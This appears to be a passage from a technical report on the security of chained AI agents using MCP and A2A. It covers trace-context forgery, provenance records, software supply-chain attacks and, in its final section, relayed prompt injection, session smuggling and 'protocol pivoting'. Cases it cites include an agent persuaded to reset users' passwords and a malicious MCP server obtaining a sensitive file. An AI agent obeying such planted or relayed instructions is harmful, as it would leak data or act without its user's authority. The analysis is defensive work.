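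SEP-2028 has no official standing. It began as a suggested change to the project's files and is not on the Model Context Protocol's list of accepted and final proposals. The protocol's roadmap gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version.

The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the method and tool headers already requires a server that reads the message body to reject any request whose headers don't match it. Trace values that appear in both the headers and the body would need the same rule, or a gateway and a server could follow different traces for one request. A false identifier would still pass if both copies contained it.

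### What a trace-id proves

Suppose the airline's server receives a purchase request with the agency's access token and the trace-id of Dana's trip. The token shows that the request came from the agency's account, but the trace-id shows only that the sender wrote that number in the request. The agency's agent may have received the trace-id from Dana's assistant, mistakenly reused it from an old booking, or made it up. The header would look the same in each case, because traceparent has no signature and no field for the organisation that started the trace.

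A random trace-id is hard to guess, but every company in the chain receives it, and so do their tracing vendors and anyone who can read their logs. Companies can't protect it like a password, by sharing it as little as possible, because tracing works only if they pass it to every system involved.

A genuine trace-id does not show permission either. It links the purchase to Dana's request, but the airline still cannot tell whether her firm allowed a non-refundable fare or a price of €590. This is harmless when engineers use traces to find faults, but it becomes a security problem when software or an investigator treats the link as evidence of who acted or what they were allowed to do.

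### Actions filed under the wrong party

The hotel broker that the agency used for Dana's trip may know her trace-id. If the broker later sends the agency an unrelated request with that trace-id, tracing software will file the request under Dana's trip. If the broker also gives the assistant's span as the parent, the request will look like a step the assistant took. W3C warns that attackers can "forge trace-id collisions that make monitoring data unusable", and OpenTelemetry warns that they can use forged headers to manipulate tracing data.

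The agency can prevent a false conclusion by storing the authenticated account with every span and attributing the action to that account. Letting software act on the trace automatically is riskier. A billing program might charge every call in a trace to the customer who started it, or a payment service might release money because the trace contains an approval. Anyone with the trace-id could then spend the firm's budget or add a fake approval.

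A company can easily hide a step by starting a new trace for it, which leaves no visible gap in the old trace. An investigator can use a trace to find steps that systems reported, but cannot conclude from it that there were no others.

### Baggage that a service obeys

For example, the agency's fare service may need a corporate client's name to apply that client's negotiated prices. An engineer could have the agency's agent write the name into baggage as the tenant, which avoids changing the programs in between. This is safe as long as only the agency's own programs write baggage. But if the agency's public server also passes on baggage from outside, another customer can log in with its own valid token and name Dana's firm as the tenant. The server authenticates that customer correctly, and the fare service then shows the customer the prices negotiated for Dana's firm.

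This makes the fare service a confused deputy. The mistake would be more serious if a later service used an entry such as `role=manager` to decide who may approve refunds. To prevent this, the agency's server should delete any tenant or role that arrives from outside and set these values itself from the caller's verified token.

Aion treats baggage as monitoring data and tells receivers to handle it as untrusted input. It reserves names that begin with "aion." for its own use and asks outside callers to avoid them. A caller can ignore this, and a forged `aion.sender.id` would look like a real one, so a receiver has to remove these entries from outside requests before it can rely on the reserved names. Aion also advises receivers to log only names on an approved list, hide sensitive values, and strip control characters, which a caller could use to insert false lines into a log.

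### Sampling flags and leaked details

W3C describes the trace flags as recommendations, and the first reason it gives is "trust and abuse". A service that obeys the sampled flag from any caller lets outsiders decide how much it records. If the service normally records 1 request in 100, a caller who sets the flag on every request makes it record 100 times as much of that caller's traffic. W3C warns that this can overload an application or increase its bill from a tracing vendor.

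A caller can also leave the flag off, and a service that always follows the flag would then keep no span for that request. Records that a company needs for security or disputes should therefore not depend on the flag.

Trace context can also leak information to partners. W3C notes that tracestate may reveal which version of monitoring software a company runs, which could help an attacker. A shared trace-id also lets partners link requests. If the agency sends the same one to the airline and the hotel broker, they can tell that the flight and the room belong to one trip. W3C considers the privacy risks of traceparent "theoretical rather than practical".

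Baggage is a bigger risk, because W3C bars personal information from traceparent and tracestate but its baggage draft accepted that baggage may contain it. The draft required systems to keep baggage within "trust boundaries", but Appelquist (2021), who reviewed the draft for W3C, found that it did not define the term. Another comment, in W3C TAG's *Distributed Tracing WG*, suggested that browsers attach baggage only to requests that go back to the site the baggage came from. When the reviewers asked whether users could protect themselves, Kanzhelev, an editor of the Trace Context standard, answered that they "must rely on application authors for protection".

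Dana would be relying on several authors at different companies. Her assistant might add the name of the customer she is visiting to the baggage so that the firm's engineers can search their logs for it. Under Aion's rules, an agent should pass baggage on unless its policy requires it to clean the data first, so the agency's agent could send the customer's name to the airline and the hotel broker. The firm cannot recall the name once the assistant has sent it to the agency.

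### Denial of service through tracestate

Code that only reads trace context can also be vulnerable. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-54788* (2026) records a flaw, published on 28 August 2026, in a Rust tracing library from the monitoring company Datadog. The library splits Datadog's entry in tracestate into name-value pairs and stores them all in memory. Versions before 0.3.3 did not limit the number or size of these pairs. An attacker could therefore send an enormous entry without logging in and use up the server's memory and processing time.

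According to the advisory text that HOL (2026) reproduces, the library read this header by default, so any internet-facing service with an affected version was exposed unless its operator had changed the setting. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 and affects only a service's availability, not the secrecy of its data. HOL's sources did not list it as exploited. Operators who could not update at once could set the library to ignore the header or limit the header's size at a proxy. The library could have avoided the flaw by enforcing W3C's limit of 256 characters per tracestate value.

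Baggage had similar flaws. SecureLayer7's *dd-trace-go Unbounded W3C Baggage Header Parsing DoS* reports that OpenTelemetry's maintainers fixed the same kind of bug in their Go, Java, .NET, JavaScript and Rust code at about the same time. Datadog's Python library had limits of 64 entries and 8,192 bytes, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3461* (2026) explains that the library applied them only to baggage it sent and accepted incoming baggage of any size.

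Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54285* argues that the JavaScript flaw had limited practical effect because Node.js, which runs such programs, rejects headers totalling more than 16,384 bytes by default. That limit does not apply to baggage in MCP's `_meta`, which is in the message body, so an MCP server that reads baggage from there needs its own limit.

### Restarting the trace at each company

The usual defence is to stop trace context at the boundary between organisations. OpenTelemetry suggests that services ignore or clean trace context from untrusted sources, and consider sending none to external services. W3C allows a service to restart the trace by discarding the incoming identifier and generating a new one. It also suggests limiting how much a service records, and treating logged-in callers differently from those who have not logged in.

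W3C also asks vendors to restart traces as rarely as possible, because each restart breaks the trace. If the agency restarts the trace, the firm's trace ends at its request to the agency. If the airline also restarts it, Dana's trip is split into three unconnected traces, and the engineers investigating the double charge must again match times and names. Losing the connection matters more with agents than with ordinary software, because a shared trace is one of the few ways the firm can learn that the agency has passed work to a hotel broker.

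The agency has three main options when a request from Dana's assistant arrives.

| What the agency does | Records that engineers can join | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Continues the firm's trace | All three companies', if they share them | An outsider can add false links |
| Restarts and discards the firm's trace-id | The agency's and the airline's | The trail back to Dana is lost |
| Restarts and stores the firm's trace-id privately | All three companies', with the agency's help | The link depends on the agency's records and honesty |

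The third option is the best default for companies that know each other only through contracts. The agency makes its own recording decisions, and the airline never sees the firm's identifier. If something goes wrong, the firm can still quote its trace-id, and the agency can look up the matching trace. The contract should state how long the agency keeps these links, because the firm cannot reconstruct them by itself. Within one company, it makes sense to continue the trace, because a single administration runs every system.

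### Could companies sign traces?

Trace Context has no signature, and neither SEP-414 nor Aion's extension adds one. W3C does describe a way to check a trace-id, in which a service derives part of it from the current time with a reversible function, so that the receiver can recover the time and see whether it is plausible. W3C suggests this as a privacy measure, to show that the trace-id does not encode personal data, and leaves the method to each service. The check would catch a month-old trace-id, but not a recent one that somebody had copied.

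Dana's firm cannot digitally sign in advance the traceparent header that the airline will receive, because the parent-id changes at every hop. Each sender could sign its own version instead. King and colleagues' proposal that agents sign part of each request would do this if that part included the trace headers. The airline could then show later that the agency had sent this trace-id with this purchase, but it would still have to trust the agency's claim that the trace began with Dana.

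If the firm signed only the trace-id, the agency could attach the trace-id and the firm's signature to a purchase that Dana never requested. To prevent this, the firm's signed statement would also have to name the purchase, the companies allowed to act on it and an expiry time. The statement would then be a delegation credential, with the trace-id as its reference number.

Companies could also sign the records they keep. In Kang and Diponegoro's example of an audit message, each event has a signature and a link to the event before it. If the agency kept its spans this way and regularly gave the firm a copy of the latest link, it could not later alter or remove an earlier span without the firm noticing. It could still record something false, but its signature would show who made the claim. Provenance records use signed statements like these for data and tools.

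## Provenance links for data, tools and content

A provenance link is a reference from an output to its sources and to the party that made it. It shows which data a step used and what came out of it, whereas a trace identifier groups the steps of one piece of work. In Dana's case, provenance links could connect the €590 fare in her itinerary to the airline's reply and the web pages the agency's agent read while comparing flights. The party that made the output often signs the link, much as a publisher can sign an Agent Card.

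Most signed links contain a digest, a short code that software computes from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file produces a different code, so the link refers to one exact version.

### The itinerary as a provenance record

In 2013 W3C published PROV, a general vocabulary for provenance. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) summarises its three core classes: an entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process, and an agent is whoever is responsible for an activity. PROV's "agent" can be a person, an organisation or a program, so Dana is one too. The table describes her itinerary in PROV's terms.

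| PROV statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| itinerary *wasGeneratedBy* trip planning | The planning run produced the itinerary |
| trip planning *used* fare quote | The run read the airline's quote (similar statements cover Dana's request and the hotel's offer) |
| trip planning *wasInformedBy* fare search | The run relied on something the airline's search produced |
| trip planning *wasAssociatedWith* agency's agent | The agency's agent carried out the run |
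| itinerary *wasAttributedTo* agency's agent | The agency's agent is responsible for the result |

If the fare turns out to be wrong, an investigator can follow these statements back from the itinerary to the airline's quote, or forward from the quote to every other itinerary that used it. But PROV is only a vocabulary, so it doesn't require anyone to record every source, and a PROV record has no signature unless its keeper adds one.

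### What each signature covers

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching provenance to files such as photographs, videos and PDFs. It calls the record a manifest, or a content credential in non-technical language. If the agency sends Dana's itinerary as a PDF, its software can attach statements about who produced the file and how. The software computes digests of the statements and the PDF, gathers them into one object and signs it. According to the reference site imgkey, this single signature protects the whole structure, so a change to the file or to any statement can be detected.

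A digest stops matching when someone compresses a photograph or saves it in another format. C2PA therefore also allows links based on watermarks or on a fingerprint of how the content looks, which survive moderate changes. But when a model reads a PDF and restates a fact from it, neither kind of link connects the new sentence to the file. As with an Agent Card, the reader also has to decide whether to trust the signer. C2PA's *Content Credentials* makes the signer's identity the basis for trusting a manifest, and C2PA maintains a separate list of signers it trusts.

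Tools often reach agents as software packages, and a build attestation is a signed record of how a package was built. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a set of guidelines for producing and checking these records. Its records use in-toto, a general format for statements about software. SLSA's fields include the package's digest, the source repository, the exact version of the source code and the platform that ran the build. The signature covers all of them, so anyone can check that the platform built the package from that source.

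SLSA grades builds by how much protection they offer. At Level 2, a hosted platform runs the build and signs the provenance record. At Level 3, the platform must also stop builds from influencing one another and prevent them from accessing the signing key. The signed record helps whoever installs the package, but an assistant that calls another company's MCP server can't see which package is running there.

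Souza and colleagues built their provenance records to explain what an agent did. They extended PROV with an activity for every tool an agent runs and every call to a language model, and linked these to the prompt, the response and the model's settings. Engineers add a marker to each tool's code, and a wrapper around the model records its calls.

| Record | Describes | Signature covers | Leaves open |
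|---|---|---|---|
| Content credential (C2PA) | A file | The file and the signer's statements about it | Whether the statements are true |
| Build attestation (SLSA, in-toto) | A software package | The package and the account of its source and build | Whether the source code is harmless |
| Workflow record (PROV-AGENT) | A run of an agent | Nothing, as the design includes no signature | Whether the keeper of the records has altered them |

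### A mail tool that changed after fifteen versions

In September 2025, postmark-mcp, a package on the public JavaScript registry npm, began copying its users' email to an address they did not control. The package was an MCP server that let AI assistants send email through the delivery service Postmark. Postmark's owner was developing a server of the same name on GitHub. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) explains that another developer copied that code and uploaded it to npm. Postmark had not published its own server there, so users had no official package to compare with the copy.

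The security company Koi, which discovered the change, reported that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every message to the publisher's address. The tool still reported success after each message, so an assistant had no sign that anything was wrong.

Koi describes a tool that users had trusted for months, with 1,500 downloads every week. But The Hacker News (2025) reports that the publisher uploaded the package on 15 September, released version 1.0.16 two days later, and had 1,643 downloads in total. If those dates are right, the package had a long version history after fifteen harmless versions, but very little use. Koi's estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day is also weak. Koi calls it a guess, and it assumes that a fifth of a week's downloads were organisations actively using the package, each sending 10 to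 50 emails a day.

If the publisher had built every version with a signed attestation, the attestations would have named the publisher's own repository, because only Postmark could have produced one naming Postmark's. A firm that accepted the package only from Postmark's repository would therefore have rejected every version, including the fifteen harmless ones. If the firm had checked only for a valid signature, it would have accepted version 1.0.16, with proof that it came from the same source as version 1.0.15.

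An attestation could also have made the added line easier to find. The publisher would have had to put the line in the linked source code, where anyone could read it, though someone would still have had to look. Koi says its software, which it sells as a defence against such packages, detected the change because the new version behaved differently.

In a workflow record like PROV-AGENT's, the theft would have looked like a normal tool call, because the record contains only what goes into a tool and what comes out. Here the assistant supplied a recipient and a text, the tool returned a success message, and the extra recipient was added in between. If the recording code had been part of the package, the publisher could have changed that too. Email logs are more useful because they list where each message went, and both Koi and Postmark told users to check them. A content credential would have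 made no difference, since a signed attachment stays valid when a thief receives a copy.

### Malicious code in genuine packages

Semgrep advises people to install MCP servers only from the companies that make them. This would have protected them from postmark-mcp, but it doesn't help when attackers compromise the genuine package. OSV (2025), a database of software vulnerabilities, lists three versions of an MCP server from Postman, a company unrelated to Postmark, as malicious. They date from November 2025 and were part of an outbreak of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads between npm packages.

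In May 2026, a related attack produced malicious packages with valid attestations. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), attackers published 84 malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a web development project, in six minutes. According to SLSA (2026), they first ran their own code inside the project's automated build system. That code planted files in a cache that the release process later reused, then took the release process's signing identity.

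The attestations accurately listed TanStack's repository, its usual release workflow and the expected build platform, because the packages did come from there. A firm that had applied the check that catches postmark-mcp, accepting TanStack's packages only from TanStack's repository, would still have installed them.

Some reports described these attestations as Level 3. The SLSA project says that npm's built-in attestations meet only Level 2, and that a Level 3 platform would have blocked the attack because it must prevent one build from planting files in another's cache. SLSA has an interest in defending its own levels, but it also concedes that no check on the resulting attestations could have repaired the damage. It says the packages could have been caught by noticing that the build runs that published them had ended in failure, which standard checking tools ignore, or by having an independent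 party rebuild them from TanStack's source, which would have given a different result.

Level 3 would not have stopped an attack on Red Hat the next month, because isolating builds does not help when the malicious code is already in the source. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, reports that attackers took over an employee's GitHub account and used it to add unreviewed code. Red Hat's systems then built at least 32 malicious packages with valid attestations. A newer part of SLSA's specification covers this case by recording whether a change went through the required review, so a firm can refuse packages that lack this evidence.

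### How a summary loses its sources

Language models cause a different problem, because they combine sources and write new text. Suppose the agency's agent reads the airline's fare rules, a hotel's offer and a travel blog, and its model writes that Dana can cancel "everything" until the evening before. A PROV record can show that the model used all three sources, but not which one the cancellation terms came from or whether the model wrongly applied the hotel's terms to the flight.

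The list of possible sources grows with each hop. If an assistant reads five summaries, each based on five other summaries, and each of those on five documents, any sentence could come from any of 125 documents. Deng, Gui and Zhang warn in *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) that a malicious page can affect agents that never read it, because they use another agent's summary or extracted data. Unless each claim is linked to its source, a receiver who learns that one page was malicious has to discard the whole summary or keep all of it.

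Souza and colleagues tried to follow decisions through a model in a workflow that imitates one under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. A 3D printer there builds metal parts layer by layer. Sensors measure each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several possible settings for the next one, and another program scores the predictions. An agent using the language model GPT-4o then chooses a setting. Its choice for one layer affects its choice for the next, so a single error can spread through a print with thousands of layers.

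Souza and colleagues demonstrated that their records could answer five types of question. An engineer could trace a decision back to the first sensor reading, see the prompt and response behind a surprising choice, or find which later layers a faulty decision affected. They call their evaluation preliminary and give no figures for how often the queries found the true cause of an error or how much the recording slowed the work.

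In all five queries, the call to the language model is a single step. The record contains the full prompt and response, but does not link parts of the response to the parts of the prompt that led to them. One query retrieves the model's response to explain the reasoning behind a decision. The model generated any reasons in that response the same way it generated the decision, and they may not have determined it.

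The system also sends every record to one central database. A laboratory can do this across its own sites, but Dana's firm, the agency and the airline have no shared database. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) recommends a chain of records with an entry for every handoff between agents. If all three companies kept such entries, they could find the handoff where a wrong claim first appeared, though not necessarily the document it came from.

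The agency could ask its model to cite a source for each claim, and ordinary software could check that the cited passage exists and contains the same price or date. This would catch invented citations but not real passages that the model had misread. For the facts that matter most, it is safer for the agency's software to copy the fare and cancellation terms from the airline's signed reply into separate fields, attach the reply, and leave only the recommendation to the model.

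### What a verified origin leaves open

A receiver can also read too much into an intact link. C2PA defines "authenticity" as a set of facts that software can verify have not been tampered with, while in ordinary English an authentic document is also reliable. imgkey's *What provenance cannot prove* warns that a valid credential, like a signed Agent Card, can contain a false claim. For example, a hotel can sign a photograph of a swimming pool it closed last year. If the agency's software labels the photograph "verified" before passing it to a model, the model may tell Dana that the hotel has a pool.

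Verifying who wrote a text doesn't give its author the right to direct the reader. Suppose the hotel's signed offer tells booking agents to choose a suite. The signature proves that the hotel wrote the instruction, but the hotel has no authority over Dana's trip. If the agency's agent followed instructions from any verified source, it would give the hotel that authority. The agency needs a separate list of parties whose instructions its agent may follow, and that list should be much shorter than the list of sources the agent reads.

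### What the records are good for

Even so, provenance records can make a recall practical. Koi warned that deleting postmark-mcp from npm did not remove it from the machines where people had installed it. A company that had recorded which version of each tool its agents loaded could have found the affected machines with one search. Similarly, if the airline discovers that it quoted the wrong cancellation terms for six hours, the agency can use its records to find every itinerary that used them and warn those customers.

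Records also make audits easier. According to SLSA, a firm can examine a few build platforms closely and let software check the packages they produce, instead of judging thousands of individual developers. In a dispute over liability, the agency could use the airline's signed quote to prove what the airline had promised. A trusted timestamp keeps such evidence useful for years. C2PA's design, for example, lets a reader check whether a signer's credential was valid at the time of signing. The same evidence could count against a company that had made a mistake, which gives some companies a reason to keep poor records.

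### Cost, privacy and gaps

According to SLSA, few organisations can verify every attestation for all the software they depend on. SLSA therefore provides for a signed summary from a verifier that has done the checks. Dana's firm would then rely on the verifier's judgement about what was good enough, which raises the same problem as trusting a partner that had a different purpose in mind.

Detailed records also expose people and businesses. Souza and colleagues' system keeps full prompts and responses, which at a travel agency would include passport details and the names of the customers Dana visits. Links to sources would reveal the agency's suppliers, which A2A lets it keep private. The agency could give the firm only digests and show the underlying documents if a dispute arose. But anyone with the digests could compute the digests of likely prices or names and look for a match, so the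 agency would have to add a secret random value to the data before computing each digest.

Missing provenance information can hide a problem. Even at Level 3, SLSA requires only a best effort at listing what went into a build, so a component missing from the list may still have been used. An attacker may also leave information out deliberately. If a firm rejects packages with bad signatures but accepts unsigned ones, an attacker only has to omit the signature. Under a sensible SLSA rule, deleting or ignoring an optional field in a record should not turn a refusal into an approval.

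To apply that rule, Dana's firm could let unsigned material influence which flight its assistant recommends, but require a signed source for the price, the dates and the account that receives the money. Refusing everything unsigned would not work, because the firm would lose most of the web and probably many of its suppliers.

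## Malicious instructions passed from agent to agent

A list of parties whose instructions an agent may follow fails when a listed party passes on an outsider's instruction. Suppose Dana's assistant ignores instructions in web pages and in email from strangers, but carries out requests from the travel agency because her firm has a contract with it. The agency's agent reads a hotel's web page that contains a planted instruction, and passes the instruction to the assistant as a step the booking needs. The assistant would have ignored the instruction on the hotel's page, but may obey it when it comes from the agency during a task that Dana started.

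### Why the relayed version works

A language model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) attributes agents' vulnerability to prompt injection to this mixing and describes detecting every form of injection as "nearly an infinite problem". Developers therefore give the model clues about which parts to obey. They may mark web content as untrusted or tell the model to take instructions only from its user and named partners.

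A relay removes these clues. The planted sentence arrives without the web page around it, and if the agency's model has reworded it, a filter for suspicious phrases may miss it. The sentence also fits the task, because the agency's model wrote it into the task. In the other direction, A2A gives everything a client sends the "user" role, so planted text that Dana's assistant picks up from her email looks to the agency like words Dana typed.

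Authentication does not help, because the relaying agent is who it claims to be. The assistant can correctly verify that the message came from the agency and that nobody altered it on the way, but this does not identify whoever wrote the malicious instruction, since that person never logged in. A stronger login could even make things worse if developers take it as a reason to let the model be less careful with that partner's messages.

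An approved partner can also change hands. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports that the security company Ox Security looked up 5,095 host names from three public registries of MCP servers. More than 2% no longer worked, and some were for sale. A buyer could impersonate the original server, and an agent with the name still on its list would keep reading the impostor's replies.

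Session smuggling is an attack that exploits the length of an A2A task. A malicious remote agent does its assigned work but slips extra instructions into the conversation before it returns the result. A2A lets remote agents ask for more information partway through a task, so an extra question doesn't look odd. The agent can also adapt each message to the last reply, unlike a web page, which has the same text for every reader.

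In Dana's case, the hotel broker's agent might ask the agency's agent for her dates, then for her employer, then for details of the firm's account. Each request would come from the expected sender, and Dana would see only the finished itinerary. Checking only the first reply and the itinerary would miss these requests. The agency has to compare each request with the task it gave the broker, which requires Dana's dates but not her firm's account details.

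### Protocol pivoting

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, uses the term "protocol pivoting" for attacks in which the instruction's influence also crosses from one protocol to another. His June 2026 Internet-Draft, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), defines the term and describes a chain that starts when planted text reaches an agent that uses MCP. That agent calls an internal service through one of its tools, then delegates a task over A2A to a second agent. The second agent trusts the task as much as it trusts the first agent, and deals with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

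Each system in this chain receives traffic it expects. The tool server receives a call from its usual client, and the second agent receives a task from an agent it already works with. Syed argues that defences designed for one protocol at a time leave the handoff between protocols unprotected.

Syed finds a similar gap within MCP. The AI application trusts the server to limit what its tools do, and the server trusts the application to have vetted the values it sends. But a model generated those values, so anyone who influenced the model's input may have influenced the values too. Syed concludes that a server must treat every value in a tool call as untrusted, even from a logged-in client.

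The draft is weaker evidence that whole chains occur, because it presents protocol pivoting as an area for further analysis and reports no test of the four steps together. Syed's scanning program, mcp-safeguard, checks one MCP server at a time for faults. He tried it on servers built to contain those faults and left validation on production systems for later. He cites separate research, MCPTox, as reporting high attack success rates against production MCP servers.

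He also overstates his case when he writes that the MCP specification has no binding security requirements. The specification forbids token passthrough and requires servers that use OAuth to check a token's audience. But those rules do not cover the values inside an authorized call, and he is right about those values.

### What the organisations fixed

Mohiuddin's reports to individual organisations concern server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an outsider choose where a server sends its requests. The server may be inside a company's network and able to reach machines the outsider cannot. An MCP tool that fetches web pages has this flaw if it accepts an address from the model without checking where the address leads.

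Press accounts disagree about how many organisations were involved. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, uses an update that Mohiuddin published in October to name the five that fixed this particular type of flaw. The Russian technology site iXBT names six in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, leaving out the Indonesian city of Tangerang and adding the security company Rapid7 and the US federal government.

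| Organisation | What the reports describe | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Google | A database tool's web client could follow a redirect to an internal address | Fixed, severity 8.0 out of 10 |
| JPMorgan Chase | One of two fetching tools accepted any address | Fixed, medium severity |
| Weaviate, a database company | A module's settings allowed addresses outside Google's services | Fixed |
| DINUM, the French government's digital directorate | The server for the national open-data platform fetched addresses that others supplied | Fixed |
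| Tangerang | The same type of flaw | Fixed |
| Rapid7 | A vulnerability in one of its tools | Fixed in September, severity 2.7 out of 10 |
| US federal government | Findings in five servers, including one for Veterans Affairs claims | Open, according to Mohiuddin |

The best-documented case involves Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases. OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), published on 31 July, covers versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. The toolbox cleaned the values that users supplied, but its web client did not properly control redirects, which send a client on to another address. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives the same description. Google added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges, and protection against domain names that resolve to a safe address during the check and to an internal one afterwards.

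JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched content for searching documentation. One checked each site against an approved list, but the other fetched any address the caller supplied. According to Mohiuddin, the bank had adapted the component from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched the caller's address, so the flaw arose in the adaptation.

In May, Mohiuddin argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. He now writes that the reports are "the moment the May argument stopped being a guess". They confirm that unrelated teams make the same mistake, but they don't show how common it is, which would also require knowing how many servers he examined without finding it. They also don't show that MCP is the cause, because request forgery was a familiar flaw in web software long before agents. MCP makes the mistake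 easier to repeat by encouraging many teams to write small servers that fetch things when a model calls them.

iXBT describes the six cases as attacks in which one agent passes a harmful instruction to another. The details support a narrower conclusion. Google's flaw was in how a web client followed redirects, and JPMorgan's was a missing check on an address. An injected agent could have supplied the harmful address, and it could have received it from another agent, but the flaws would have existed with one agent in the system. The fixes show that the second step of Mohiuddin's chain, in which a tool call reaches an internal service, was possible at several organisations. They leave open whether the later steps, starting with a second agent accepting a task from the first, would have followed.

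Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec considers protocol pivoting a kind of prompt injection, according to iXBT. He is right about how it starts, since the attack fails if the first model ignores the planted text. Mohiuddin's term is still useful to defenders, because one team may manage a company's MCP servers and another its A2A agents, and each may assume that the other checks what passes between them.

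Severity scores have the same gap. Google's score of 8.0 is based on an attacker who needs no login or help from a user and could read and alter sensitive data through the toolbox. The scoring system has separate entries for harm to other systems that an attacker reaches through the flawed one, and OSV's record sets all of them to "none". A low score such as Rapid7's 2.7 could also understate the harm in a long chain, though this remains unproven until someone demonstrates such a chain.

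### Measuring obedience between agents

To measure how relaying an instruction through another agent affects compliance, an experimenter has to compare how often an agent follows the same instruction from a stranger and from another agent. If every instruction in a test comes through an agent, a high compliance rate may only mean that the model obeys anyone.

*Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (2026) applies this kind of matched design to a related question, what an agent passes on. In the experiment, an agent reads a record through a local MCP tool and writes a message to a remote A2A agent. The researchers label the record "confidential" or "public", vary approval from the remote side, and measure whether fields from the record appear word for word in the message.

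The setup matters for planted instructions as well as for leaks, because an agent that copies text from a tool's result into a message can copy an instruction along with it. But a model can also paraphrase an instruction, and a measure of exact copying would not count that. The label is also vulnerable because it is text in the record, and an attacker who can edit the record may be able to change "confidential" to "public".

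Other test sets mostly cover a single protocol. MCPHunt, from April 2026, places marked values in one MCP server and tracks them to others, and A2ASecBench includes six attacks at different stages of an A2A exchange. Both can find faults that matter in a chain, but a company could pass both and still have an unsafe handover from MCP to A2A.

### Treating other agents' messages as untrusted

iXBT draws the lesson that even an internal agent should not gain the right to sensitive operations merely because its request came from inside the network. Security staff call this approach zero trust. In Dana's case, her assistant would read the agency's messages with the same suspicion as an email from a stranger.

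Agents are meant to accept work from each other, so an assistant that ignored every instruction in the agency's messages could not answer a question about Dana's departure time. A workable rule depends on what the message asks for as well as who sent it. The assistant could answer the agency's requests for travel dates or a choice between flights, and refuse anything else until a person has looked at it. Someone at the firm has to write such a rule for each partner and update it when the partner offers something new.

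Companies can also run a filter that looks for injected instructions. This catches some attacks and takes little work to add, but legitimate text often contains instructions too. A strict filter might remove a hotel's note that guests must phone before arriving late. According to Ox Security's summary of Anthropic's position, a model's detection of malicious content is a best-effort heuristic and not a security boundary.

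### Separating data from instructions

A firmer approach limits what a message can contain. The separate fields that keep a model from garbling fares and cancellation terms also help here, because ordinary software reads them. A model with no access to tools could summarise any remaining free text for Dana. A planted instruction might distort that summary, but it could not make the assistant do anything.

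Separation gives up some of the flexibility that made free text attractive, because the two companies have to agree on fields in advance. An unusual request, such as a seat near a colleague travelling on another booking, has no field to go in. Separation also protects less than it seems to, as the request-forgery cases show. A web address in a field for web addresses can still send a server to a machine it should not contact, so the software that reads the field has to check the value as well as its type.

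### Checking permission at the tool

An agent that has accepted a bad instruction can do only what its tools allow. Hackaday describes a 2026 case in which Meta's customer-service agent could change the contact details and passwords of users' accounts. Strangers persuaded it to do so for several well-known accounts, in some cases without the verification code it had requested. If the software that changed passwords had itself required a valid code, persuading the agent to skip that step would not have been enough to change a password. This case involved only one agent, but the same check would protect a tool from an instruction passed through several agents.

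For tools that fetch web content, Syed advises servers to check the network address at the moment of connection, since a domain name can point to a different address a second after an earlier check. Servers should not follow redirects by default, and the operating system should separately limit which addresses the program can reach, in case the program's own check fails. These measures do not depend on a model recognising an attack, but they make tools somewhat less useful. A documentation tool with a list of approved sites cannot read a new site until someone adds it, and refusing redirects breaks some ordinary links. Syed also says servers must not run tools before MCP's opening handshake, but this rule is out of date for servers on the July 2026 version, which removed the handshake.

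The protocols leave most of these decisions to whoever builds the tool. *AgentRFC* (2026), a study of five agent protocols, finds that A2A does not specify when an agent needs consent or what operators must record, and that MCP does not require a consent step for sensitive tools. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that MCP's July version shifted more enforcement from the protocol to companies' own endpoints and developers, where network security tools cannot see attacks. The change affects relayed instructions less than Kale's argument suggests, because the old session ID showed only which connection a request belonged to, not who originated it.

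Permission checks also miss harmful requests that the rules allow, such as cancelling another customer's booking through the agency's account. Isolating the agent leaves a similar gap. Hackaday reports that Microsoft has announced MXC, a framework that confines an agent to certain files or to a temporary virtual machine. This protects the rest of the computer, but Hackaday questions how much it helps when the agent has full access to its user's email.

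### Asking a person

A firm can require Dana's consent before her assistant spends money, sends out personal details or changes a booking. This can catch a request that is within the rules but makes no sense, such as a second hotel room for a person travelling alone. It works only if the right person sees what is about to happen. The ServiceNow agent that AppOmni tested asked for confirmation in the conversation the impersonator was using, so the impersonator could agree.

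In a chain of agents, a request for approval may itself be misleading. If the agency's agent has picked up a planted instruction, its request will describe the step as an ordinary part of the booking. The assistant's software should therefore build the confirmation page from the action it is about to take, showing the amount and the recipient, and leave out the explanation that came with the request.

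Each question also takes time and attention. A trip with twenty bookings and changes could produce twenty questions, and after the tenth Dana may approve without reading or choose a setting that stops the questions. In a test by Ox Security, a user of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the older model Haiku 3.5, let a malicious MCP server read a harmless file and chose "always allow". The server then requested a sensitive file and received it without another question to the user. Ox says Anthropic replied that this was the setting's documented behaviour. A newer model might refuse the second request, but the software would still not ask the user about it.

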